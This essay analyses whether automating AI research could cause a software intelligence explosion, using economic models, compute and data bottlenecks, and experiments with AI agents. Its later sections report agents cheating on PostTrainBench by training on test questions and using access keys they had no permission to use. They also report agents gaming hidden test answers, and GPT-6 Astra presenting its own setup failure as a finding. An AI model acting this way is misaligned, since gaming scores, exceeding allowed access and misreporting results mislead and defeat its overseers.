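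The data involved a lot of guesswork. Wages come from company accounts where these exist and otherwise from job advertisements and salary websites. Chip prices are rental rates for the chips each company was probably using. Staff numbers include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu's only source on experimental compute was a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company in every year.

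They fitted two models to these data, with opposite results. The first uses computing power as the input to research and gives a σ of 2.58, which means researchers and chips are good substitutes. The second uses the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, and gives a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would make extra researchers useless without extra experiments.

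The results differ because computing power got cheaper while large experiments got more expensive. If the price of a calculation falls tenfold and the largest AI model needs 100 times as many calculations, an experiment at a given fraction of that model's size costs ten times as much. Meanwhile, wages shrank as a share of spending. In the first model, companies spent a larger share on computing power while its price fell, as they would if it could replace researchers. In the second, they spent a larger share on large experiments while the price of those rose, which makes sense only if companies couldn't do without them.

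Neither model is convincing. Adding the size of the largest training runs to the first model lowered σ from 2.58 to about zero, which should not have happened if raw computing power were the right measure. The second model depends more heavily on the weakest data, where experimental compute is assumed to be always a third of training compute. Under that assumption, the number of large experiments a company can run never changes, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the estimate could be "badly wrong" if the true ratio changed.

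They also repeated the analysis with different subsets of the data and different ways of measuring prices. The second model's estimate was never much above zero. The first model's estimate fell to 1.49 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with a different calculation of chip prices. The paper describes all these results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is on the other side of the threshold from the model's original estimate. In the formula above, a value of 0.89 would cap research effort at about 325 times its starting level, which is high enough to allow a large burst of progress before the cap is reached.

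The study doesn't determine σ. Chan and colleagues conclude that a software explosion looks impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but that it is unclear whether experiments have to.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, asks whether the important improvements researchers discover show up in small models or only in large ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the answer in the history of language models. Anson Ho and colleagues had estimated in 2024 that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to trace that gain to particular innovations.

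The researchers started with a small modern model and swapped its components for older versions, one at a time. These included the optimizer, the rule for adjusting the network during training, and the method of telling the network where each word comes in a sentence. After each swap, they measured how much more computing power the model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most innovations saved less than half of the computing power. All the changes together, including the switch to the transformer from the LSTM (an older design that reads text one piece at a time), made training 7.9 times more efficient. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7 times, so the innovations' effects partly overlapped.

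Adding published estimates for improvements the researchers couldn't test, such as better training data, brought the total to about 76-fold, leaving a factor of 290 unexplained.

Next, they trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and found that the transformer's efficiency advantage grew with scale, from about eightfold at a modest level of accuracy to 29-fold at a higher one. They extrapolated that, at the training budget of a typical notable model in 2023 rather than the very largest, an early transformer would be 352 times as efficient as an LSTM. Switching from the "Kaplan" rule to the "Chinchilla" rule also helped more at large scale. The Kaplan rule, which developers had been following, put too much of a growing budget into bigger models and too little into more data, while the Chinchilla rule increases both equally. The switch gave another 3.7-fold gain. With the smaller innovations,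 the total gain came to 3,360-fold, and these two changes account for 88 per cent of it when measured in doublings.

For small models, the gain over the same period may have been only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law would bring in ten years. Much of what looks like steady progress in algorithms may therefore come from using a few good ideas on ever larger computers. Gundlach and colleagues give an example in which a company trains larger and larger transformers of the same modern type and discovers nothing new. Its algorithms seem to improve by 63 per cent a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with an ordinary transformer.

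A shortage of chips could also stop researchers from finding such ideas. An innovation worth a factor of 352 in a large model might look unremarkable in a small one, or even make it worse.

The exact figures are uncertain. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), so the 352-fold gain is an extrapolation over several orders of magnitude, and a small error in the slope would change it a lot. The LSTMs might also have performed better with different settings. The study stops in 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length. But the basic finding, that the size of a gain can depend on the size of the model, doesn't rely on the exact figures.

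Cunningham and colleagues show how this could end an explosion. In their extreme example, an AI system's capability equals its training compute multiplied by the smaller of two numbers, the quality of its algorithms and its training compute. If training compute is stuck at 100, better algorithms increase capability only until their quality reaches 100.

They also suggest, in reply, that companies may have found ideas that suit large computers because their computing power was growing, which made those ideas worth looking for. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips would look for ideas that work in small training runs, as some academics already do. This is plausible, but nobody knows how many such ideas there are, and we can't estimate the number from the last decade, because the leading companies' computing power never stopped growing.

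### Getting more out of the same chips

Small experiments can already predict some results in large models. Chan and colleagues cite the research behind the Kaplan and Chinchilla rules as evidence, and expect that more research could improve the predictions. The Kaplan rule is weaker evidence, though, because later researchers traced its error partly to the small size of the models it was based on. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that following it made a typical notable model of 2023 about four times less efficient to train. That loss of efficiency is real but modest compared with the gains possible in an intelligence explosion.

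Better researchers would also choose better experiments and stop unpromising ones early. Forethought cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone in the field were as good as the best person instead of the median one. The median guess was six times. Eight guesses are thin evidence, but they point to an effect that estimates of σ leave out, because those estimates measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster.

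A third reply is that software progress reduces the computing power each experiment needs. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Both inputs double, so research effort doubles whatever the value of σ, and the condition for an explosion is again that r is above 1. The weak point of this reply is its assumption that experiments don't have to grow with the largest models.

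That assumption fails if experiments have to be a fixed fraction of the size of the largest training run. Whitfill and Wu point out that if a company uses its efficiency gains to train a better model, its experiments need better models too, and the gains cancel out. The company could avoid this for a while by keeping its models' ability constant and only reducing the computing power they need. Even then, most experiments involve training models, while AIs doing research only need to be run. If training efficiency improves more slowly than running efficiency, the shortage of experiments returns.

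Forethought answers that algorithms kept improving over the past ten years even though the world could run fewer and fewer experiments near the size of the largest training runs, which grew much faster than the supply of AI chips. This is good evidence against a σ close to zero. The evidence is weaker if Gundlach and colleagues are right that some of the measured improvement came from the growth of the training runs themselves.

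Forethought's best guess is that σ lies between 0.83 and 1. In the table, those two values give similar results with 100 times as many researchers but very different results with a million times as many, so chips would limit the later stages of an explosion more than the early ones. Forethought gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software progress alone could multiply effective training compute by at least 100,000 in less than a year. The range reflects one researcher's judgement of these arguments, not a measurement.

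### How companies use their computing power

Companies' spending shows how much they now rely on experiments. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies' total spending on research and development with the estimated cost of the training runs that produced their released models.

| Company | Period | Spending on computing power for research and development | Share for final training runs |
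|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest of the spending went to experiments, but also to synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. Outsiders don't know how it was divided among these. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so they account for a smaller share of the computation than of the spending.

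These figures give more reason to doubt the ratio that Whitfill and Wu used. Epoch AI notes that nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates "training" from "research" spending, and much of the training budget evidently went to something other than final runs. An error in the ratio would affect their estimates of σ only if the factor by which it was wrong changed over time.

By the same figures, a company could not free many chips for experiments by giving up other work. OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion in 2024 on running models for users. Moving all of that money and the cost of its final training runs into the rest of its research would have given that research only about 50 per cent more computing power. An automated workforce would need some of those chips to run.

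### Training data as a second scarce input

More researchers and chips may not help if models have nothing new to learn from. Language models learned most of what they know from internet text, and Chan and colleagues report that the supply of such text is growing too slowly to sustain even the current pace of progress beyond 2028. Companies also pay experts to demonstrate difficult tasks, but people may struggle to produce useful demonstrations for systems that are better than they are.

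Better data may also explain some of the progress that researchers credit to algorithms. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the possibility that most software progress comes from better data. The size of this effect is unclear. According to Gundlach and colleagues, a large comparison found that most older collections of web text were within a factor of three of each other in training efficiency, though the creators of one newer collection claimed a tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering web text brings a one-time improvement, but that the data for later stages of training could keep growing because AI systems can help produce it.

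One way to produce training data is to have models generate synthetic data. In mathematics and programming, a model can attempt a problem many times while a computer checks each answer, for example by running the model's program. Training then makes the successful approaches more likely. No person has to know the solution, so the method can work on problems too hard for human experts to solve. It requires a reliable check and a supply of suitable problems.

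Automatic checking suits AI research fairly well. An AI agent can change a training program, run it and see whether the model learns faster. But each check is an experiment that uses computing power, so this method relieves a shortage of data but increases the demand for chips. If a change's effect shows up only in a large model, the check has to be run on a large model too, so the problem of scale remains.

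In fields such as biology, getting feedback often requires slow and expensive work in the physical world. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think it plausible that AI systems will get rapidly better at improving algorithms while their other abilities advance more slowly. Those other abilities could catch up if the systems discovered algorithms that learn from far fewer examples, because the shortage of data would then matter less in every field.

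## Calculations for partly automated research

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* begins its forecast at the point where AI systems can do all AI research. Until then, an r above 1 isn't enough to make progress speed up. Suppose a company has 1,000 human researchers and AI systems that do the work of another 250. If the systems become 1 per cent more efficient, the company gains the work of 2.5 researchers, or 0.2 per cent more research. A fully automated company would gain 1 per cent, so the feedback at the partly automated company is a fifth as strong. Even if r is 1.5, the strength of that feedback is only 0.3, and the company's progress would slow down if it stopped adding staff and chips.

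Weak links make the calculation harder. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* describes a model in which growth becomes explosive once AI does just 13 per cent of tasks. The figure is that low because the model sets σ at 1, which rules out weak links.

Two papers from autumn 2026 use quantities researchers can estimate now instead of assuming full automation. Cunningham and colleagues ask how much research effort a company gains when its AI models become more capable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI, examines how quickly AI is taking over research tasks and how cheaply it does them.

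### The strength of the loop

The standard model goes straight from better algorithms to more AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues divide the loop into three links. More efficient algorithms make AI models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and research effort produces more efficient algorithms. Each link has an elasticity, and the strength of the whole loop is their product. Progress keeps accelerating without any growth in staff or chips if

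(return to research) × (response of research effort to capability) × (response of capability to efficiency) > 1

The return to research is r. With full automation, the workforce grows in step with efficiency, so the other two terms multiply to 1 and the condition is again that r exceeds 1. At the company with 1,000 human researchers, these terms multiply to only 0.2.

To put numbers into the condition, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one scale. The calculation has three steps:

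1. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the return to research is about 1.
2. The response of capability to efficiency is about 6.5, which means that a 1 per cent gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to a model's score. This comes from the effect of training compute, where a tenfold increase adds about 15 points, on the assumption that better algorithms have the same effect as more chips.
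3. For that 1 per cent gain to lead to another, 0.065 points must raise research effort by 1 per cent. A whole point must therefore raise it by about 15 per cent.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7. Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15 per cent more productive.

The paper estimates the actual gain at 9 per cent per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, compounded. To meet the condition, the gain over the same period would have had to be roughly tenfold.

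At 9 per cent a point, the strength of the loop is just under 0.6. In the model, with feedback of that strength, a permanent 1 per cent increase in human research effort eventually makes algorithms a little over 2 per cent more efficient, compared with 1 per cent without feedback. But AI progress would still slow down if people stopped adding staff and chips.

### How firm is the 9 per cent?

The figure is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their gains. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report that also relied on a staff survey. It objected to the sample size and the framing of the questions, and noted that people find it hard to judge such effects. Research as a whole also speeds up by less than the engineers do, because experiments still need chips. If labour accounts for a third of research effort and σ is 1,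 a fourfold gain in labour raises research effort by only 59 per cent, or about 3 per cent for each point of capability.

But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. Suppose productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four. Each of the first 12 points would then have added 6 per cent, and each of the last four 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. According to the paper, the gain per point is probably rising, since moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

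The paper also outlines a way to estimate the gain without a survey. Older research on the trade-off between better models and more computation implies that one extra point of capability is worth about as much as running 15 to 30 per cent more copies of the AI. The increase in research effort is that percentage multiplied by the share of the research budget spent on running AI. To reach 15 per cent, a company would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI, but companies don't publish this share.

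In a note published by METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Newer evidence suggests that the feedback has become stronger. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's AI is now advancing about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

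Progress can speed up without stronger feedback, so a doubled pace doesn't show that the loop has passed the threshold. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a model in which feedback can also pass the threshold before anyone notices progress speeding up. Measuring the loop's strength requires knowing how much research effort each recent gain in capability has added.

### Narrow acceleration and growth spurts

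The loop needs only the abilities that help to improve algorithms, which Cunningham and colleagues call *narrow* capabilities. *Broad* capabilities, which matter to the rest of the economy, might improve with them, but the condition for acceleration doesn't require it.

Suppose that algorithms take a year to double in efficiency and then only six months to double again. If the first doubling adds four points of broad capability and the second adds two, broad capability rises by four points a year throughout. Research on algorithms has become twice as fast, but the rest of the economy has not accelerated. This could happen if training data for other kinds of work is scarce.

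Recent tests by METR suggest that AI's narrow abilities are ahead of its broader ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's measurements. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models are still improving exponentially at some tasks but remain weaker at judgement than at coding. When models designed new tests of AI ability, METR's staff found none of them useful.

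Designing good tests is part of AI research, so weak judgement could also limit the narrow loop. Cunningham and colleagues model this by dividing algorithms into a part that AI helps to improve and a part that it doesn't. Suppose each part accounts for half the cost of training a model. If AI makes the first part ten times cheaper, the total cost falls by 45 per cent and efficiency rises 1.8-fold. If AI makes it a hundred times cheaper, efficiency rises 1.98-fold. Efficiency can never double, because the other half of the cost remains. Progress could therefore accelerate sharply for a while and then stall, which the paper calls a *growth spurt*.

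A spurt can also end because one kind of improvement runs out. For example, if the low-level programs that run a model use 50 per cent of a chip's capacity, better programs can at most double its output. According to the paper, AI is likely to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, and least with new model designs, where testing takes many. If so, the first visible acceleration may come from the improvements that run out soonest.

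### Why capability and efficiency must both improve

In Tadepalli's model, *capability* means specifically the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, written α. *Efficiency* is how much work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. If an AI that can already write code starts writing better code with the same computing power, that counts as a gain in efficiency.

The tasks left to people are the weak links. With L human researchers and unlimited AI labour, the most research a company could do is

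L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

Tadepalli sets σ at 0.61. If AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks, the company can do at most about 370 times as much research as its staff could do alone. The table gives other cases calculated from the model's equations.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour equal to 10 times the human staff | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 times as much research | 5.8 times | 5.9 times |
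| 90% | 11 times | 210 times | 370 times |
| 99% | 11 times | 960 times | 130,000 times |

In the top row, making AI a hundred times more efficient raises research effort by only about a third, because people are still needed for half of the tasks. In the first column of results, raising AI's share of the tasks from 90 to 99 per cent makes no difference, because the company has only 11 times its original labour and no division of the tasks can produce more.

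An explosion on fixed chips and staff therefore requires both kinds of progress to be fast enough. Suppose that a 1 per cent improvement in AI technology raises efficiency by η (eta) per cent and shrinks the share of tasks left to people by μ (mu) per cent. With λ and β as before, the two conditions are

- Efficiency: λη > β
- Capability: λμ > (1 − σ)β

The model never reaches full automation, but an explosion can still occur if the human share keeps shrinking fast enough.

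### Putting numbers on the two conditions

Nobody can observe η or μ directly, so Tadepalli converts each condition into a return that, like r, must be above 1. The efficiency return is the estimate of 1.07 for r given earlier, which comes from efficiency growing about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold (0.92 and 0.86 on a logarithmic scale).

The capability return depends on METR's time horizon, here the length of the tasks that AI completes half the time. The calculation goes as follows:

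1. Since 2023, this length has doubled every 131 days.
2. Software accounts for about 46 per cent of the growth and extra chips for the rest, so with a fixed stock of chips the length would double about every 285 days.
3. Longer tasks make up a shrinking share of research work. Each doubling in the length AI can handle lets it take over about 60 per cent of the work that people still have to do.
4. That raises the ceiling on research about tenfold.
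5. Research effort takes slightly longer to double than task length does, about 294 days. In that time the ceiling rises about 11-fold, which is 3.45 doublings.

The capability return is 3.45, with a 95 per cent range of 0.60 to 8.22. The range for the efficiency return is 0.45 to 2.52. Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of the simulations. Only the efficiency condition failed in 37 per cent, only the capability condition failed in 7 per cent, and both failed in the remaining 7 per cent.

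The 49 per cent depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose and is not the probability of an explosion. The model leaves out the need for chips to run experiments, which could prevent an explosion even if both conditions held. It includes AI that chooses research directions better than any person only as a gain in efficiency on that task, although such AI could make an explosion stronger.

The finding that efficiency is the likelier obstacle is less sensitive to these choices, because efficiency had the lower of the two returns in 80 per cent of the simulations. But the efficiency return combines four estimates that disagree. Half the weight goes to an estimate of 1.36, from a study of how much cheaper it has become to run models that reach a given score on science questions. A sixth goes to an estimate of about 0.1, based on progress in language models that doesn't depend on their size. Leaving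 out this lowest estimate would raise the combined return from 1.07 to about 1.26. Reducing the 1.07 by just over 6 per cent would bring it below the threshold.

### Why the two verdicts differ

The return to research is nearly the same in both calculations, at 1 in one and 1.07 in the other. They differ mainly in the stage of automation they consider. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the help that AI has recently given researchers is enough to sustain acceleration, and conclude that it probably isn't. Tadepalli asks whether progress would eventually accelerate as AI took over more of the work, if the relationships measured in recent years held.

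Both answers could be right. Suppose the company with 1,000 human researchers has AI that could do most of its research tasks, but only enough chips for AI to supply a fifth of its research labour. In Tadepalli's model, its feedback strength is about 0.21, a fifth of 1.07. With fixed inputs, progress would slow at first and start to accelerate only after efficiency gains had raised AI's share of the labour above about 93 per cent. The simulations don't show how long that would take.

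Acceleration would also be weak at first. With a return of 1.07, each doubling of all the research done so far would raise the growth rate by about 5 per cent. A value just above the threshold counts as an explosion in the simulations because the growth rate never stops rising, even if it takes a very long time to become high.

The papers also measure AI's contribution differently. Cunningham and colleagues use engineers' reports of their own productivity, which reflect every obstacle the engineers face, including slow experiments and tasks that AI can't do. Tadepalli infers the contribution from the length of test tasks, so obstacles that the tests leave out don't affect the result. The first method is better for judging the present, if engineers can estimate their own gains. The second can be more informative about later stages of automation, but it assumes that real research tasks resemble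 the tests.

### What happens if the trends bend

Both calculations use past data to set a parameter, and neither assumes that a past trend will continue. If companies hired more slowly and progress slowed in proportion, the returns would stay the same. They would change if progress slowed while research effort kept growing as before, or if the recent measurements were wrong. The table shows how the results change when only one input changes.

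| Input | Gain per point needed in Cunningham and colleagues (estimate: 9%) | Efficiency return in Tadepalli | Capability return in Tadepalli |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 15% | 1.07 | 3.45 |
| Efficiency grows twofold a year | 24% | 0.81 | 3.45 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year | 7% | 2.68 | 3.45 |
| Research effort grows twofold a year | 10% | 1.33 | 4.28 |
| Task length doubles every 196 days | 15% | 1.07 | 2.31 |
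| Task length doubles every 18 months | 15% | 1.07 | 0.82 |

A different rate of efficiency growth can reverse both conclusions. If efficiency grows more than about sevenfold a year, the estimated 9 per cent is already enough for self-sustaining acceleration. Published estimates go as high as tenfold, so the conclusion that the loop is still too weak depends heavily on assuming threefold growth.

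Task length has no effect on the first calculation and little on the second. The doubling time for task length was 196 days over the whole period from 2019 to 2025. Using that figure instead of 131 days still leaves the capability return at 2.31, and the return falls below 1 only if the doubling time is longer than about 15 months. The trend had not clearly changed by November 2026, when Kinniment and colleagues published their update, though the update's title describes these abilities as "getting harder to measure".

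The measurements have become less reliable as models have begun to complete most of the tasks in the older test. METR (2026) found that correcting one statistical mistake lowered results for recent models by up to 20 per cent, and results for earlier models by less. A 20 per cent reduction is about a third of a doubling, which is small compared with the roughly eight doublings since 2023.

Whether the trend applies to real research matters more. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's results with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time, the extrapolated task lengths are 33 times those at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. A constant gap would not change Tadepalli's result, because the formula uses only the growth rate. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal task lengths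 grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolated. If task lengths in real work keep growing more slowly, the capability return is lower than 3.45, and capability could become the obstacle instead of efficiency.

The step from task length to the share of research automated is weaker still. The figure of 60 per cent for each doubling comes from the 15 test tasks that took people more than four hours, and none took longer than 18.5 hours. Including tasks of one to four hours lowers that figure to about 30 per cent and the capability return to about 1.4. Research projects can last for months, and the formula assumes that the pattern found in tasks of a day or less also holds for them. If long projects make up more of AI research than the formula implies, people would go on doing more of the work for longer, even if task lengths kept doubling every 131 days.

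## Experiments with AI systems as researchers

The two calculations for partly automated research estimate AI's contribution from staff surveys and trends in test results. A more direct method is to give AI systems a research problem and compare their work with people's. Each such experiment covers one turn of the loop, in which an AI system improves some part of how people build AI.

In RE-Bench, METR's 2024 set of seven machine-learning problems, the best agents scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. The experts narrowly overtook them at eight hours and scored twice as high at 32, because the agents gained little from extra time. Those agents are long out of date, and by 2026 newer ones could keep making progress on a research problem for days.

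### Searching for faster code

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, improves computer programs by a kind of artificial evolution. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the system keeps a population of programs, a language model alters some of the better ones, and an evaluator scores the results. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025), a survey of AI agents in science, lists data centre scheduling, circuit design and matrix multiplication among AlphaEvolve's tasks. Matrix multiplication matters most here because it makes up much of the work of training a language model. Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve made one such routine 23 per cent faster than the version its experts had designed, which cut the training time of its Gemini models by 1 per cent.

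Those two figures imply that the routine took only about 5 per cent of training time. Even an infinitely fast version would have shortened training by no more than that, so further gains depend on finding other parts to improve. People did much of that work. The user typically supplies the evaluator, and *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months learning how to specify their problems so that the system would produce valid solutions.

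*The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who now works independently, let AI agents run about 700 experiments in two days. The agents worked on nanochat, his code for training a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. Training the original GPT-2 took a week and cost about $43,000. At the end of January, training with nanochat took 3.04 hours on eight modern chips and cost about $73, according to Karpathy (quoted in Willison, 2026).

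The time was down to 2.02 hours when the agents started. They could edit only one file and kept only changes that improved the score. Schmid reports in *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption* that about 20 changes were real improvements, which together cut the time by 11 per cent, to 1.80 hours. The agents found mistakes that Karpathy had missed in code he had already tuned carefully. But this was not a controlled study, and nobody measured what a person could have done in the same two days.

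A public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun allows a better comparison with people. Contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight chips. METR (2026) classified all 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026. Together, these records cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. Four of them are credited to an AI agent alongside a person. One of these agents found that one of the program's settings had had no effect for months, which no one had noticed.

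METR rated none of the four ideas as deep. It warns against reading much into this, since four randomly chosen recent human records might look similar, and nobody has published how many attempts failed or how much computing power the agents used. Shallow and moderate ideas also produced a speed-up of about 21-fold out of the contest's total of 31-fold, or nearly nine-tenths of the doublings. Some of these ideas consisted of adopting software that other people had just written. The deeper ideas included Muon, a new optimizer that developers later used to train much larger models. Agents that produce only ordinary improvements could therefore achieve large speed-ups in a contest like this and still miss some of the ideas that matter most elsewhere.

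### Training a better model

*PostTrainBench* (2026) tests a larger part of the process. Post-training is the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. An agent gets a small raw model, one chip and ten hours to raise the model's score on a particular benchmark. The agent chooses the data and methods without human help. The final score is an average over four models and seven benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *PostTrainBench* page.

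In March 2026 the best agent in *PostTrainBench* reached 23.2 per cent, compared with 51.1 per cent for the versions that the models' developers had post-trained themselves. A later version of the paper gives 27.9 per cent for the best agent. The comparison is uneven because the agents, unlike the developers, were limited to ten hours on one chip but could concentrate on a single benchmark. One agent, GPT-5.1 Codex Max, trained a small Google model to score 89 per cent on a test of using software tools, higher than Google's own version scored.

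Some agents cheated by training on the test questions, downloading a finished model instead of training one, or generating data with access keys they had found and had no permission to use. In a self-improvement loop, cheating like this would raise the next model's score without making it better at research.

*Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (November 2026) uses tasks of this kind to train models rather than test them. It creates many post-training problems and collects records of agents working on them, which developers can use to train a model to be better at post-training. This is closer to recursive self-improvement than the other experiments because the model learns a skill that helps produce better models.

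### An open research problem

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that a team of AI agents had outperformed human researchers on an open problem in AI safety, which is how to train a strong model using only the judgements of a weaker one. The problem matters because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. A method scores 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would have if trained on correct answers.

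Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents worked 800 hours in total, whereas two people working eight hours a day for a week would put in 112. The agents also had the human researchers' methods to start from, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes their work as "five further days" after the humans' seven. So the experiment doesn't show that an agent is better than a person hour for hour, but at about $22 an hour, an agent doesn't have to be better to be worth using.

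The agents' ideas carried over only partly to other problems. Their best method also worked on mathematics and programming, while another worked on mathematics but failed on programming. The team then used Anthropic's production training system to try a method, which had scored 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4, but the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Wen and colleagues suspect they applied the method badly, but they also found that the agents' ideas tended to exploit features of the particular models and data they were working with.

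The agents also gamed the score in ways none of the researchers had predicted. For example, they worked out some hidden test answers by submitting both possible answers to a question and seeing which one raised the score.

The experiment also gives early evidence of how well copies of one model work in parallel. Duplication was a serious problem even with nine agents, which soon converged on a few similar ideas when left to choose their own directions. When the researchers gave each agent a different, loosely described direction, there was much less duplication, and the team progressed much faster and achieved a better final result.

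A system described in *Nature* in March 2026 attempts the whole research process, from generating ideas to running experiments and writing papers. Chan and colleagues submitted three of its papers to a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference and report that one passed peer review. Workshops have lower standards than the main conferences, and passing peer review doesn't show that a paper's findings would help build a better AI system.

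### Does AI make human researchers faster?

For now, people and AI do most AI research together, so trials of human productivity are closer to current practice. In the first half of 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers working on open-source software they knew well, and randomly allowed or forbade AI for each of 246 tasks. The programmers took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed. They had expected it to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20 per cent.

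The slowdown is out of date, but it still matters that the programmers overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5. If the Anthropic engineers who reported a fourfold gain were wrong by the same factor, their true gain would be about 2.7-fold. Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of the gain per point of capability would then fall from 9 to about 6 per cent, even further below the 15 per cent needed for self-sustaining acceleration. The engineers used much better tools on different work, though, so their error could easily be larger or smaller.

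METR's next round, published in February 2026, suggested a speed-up. Programmers who had also taken part in the first trial took about 18 per cent less time with AI, and new recruits took about 4 per cent less, though neither result was statistically distinguishable from no effect. METR thought these figures probably understated the benefit, because many programmers did not want to do certain tasks without AI any more and kept those tasks out of the trial. This kind of trial gets harder to run as AI becomes more useful, because fewer people are willing to work without it.

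*My picture of the present in AI* estimates that research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic was sped up about 1.4-fold at the start of 2026 and 1.6-fold a few months later. These figures are a commentator's estimate, not the result of a trial. If labour accounts for a third of research effort and σ is 1, a 1.6-fold gain in labour increases research by only about 17 per cent.

### Passing a test and doing the job

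An automatic score can miss much of what makes work useful. In March 2026, METR published a study in which maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed AI-written code changes from SWE-bench, a standard programming benchmark. They would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the automatic tests, even after METR adjusted for maintainers also rejecting some human work. The changes came from AI systems of 2024 and 2025, so the rejection rate may have fallen since.

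*The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes an October 2026 round of tests in which Epoch AI gave six newer models 11 tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Staff graded the results by the standard they expect of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65 per cent of the requirements on average, but the work on every task would still have needed revision or been rejected. The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22 per cent of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these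 failures as an important finding about the models.

A second round followed in November, with Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the employee standard, not even the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

This test covers a small organisation that studies AI rather than building it, so it provides little evidence of how well the models would write training code. Models can also cross the threshold quickly on individual tasks. Epoch AI dropped one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try. Epoch AI's staff now partly automate that step.

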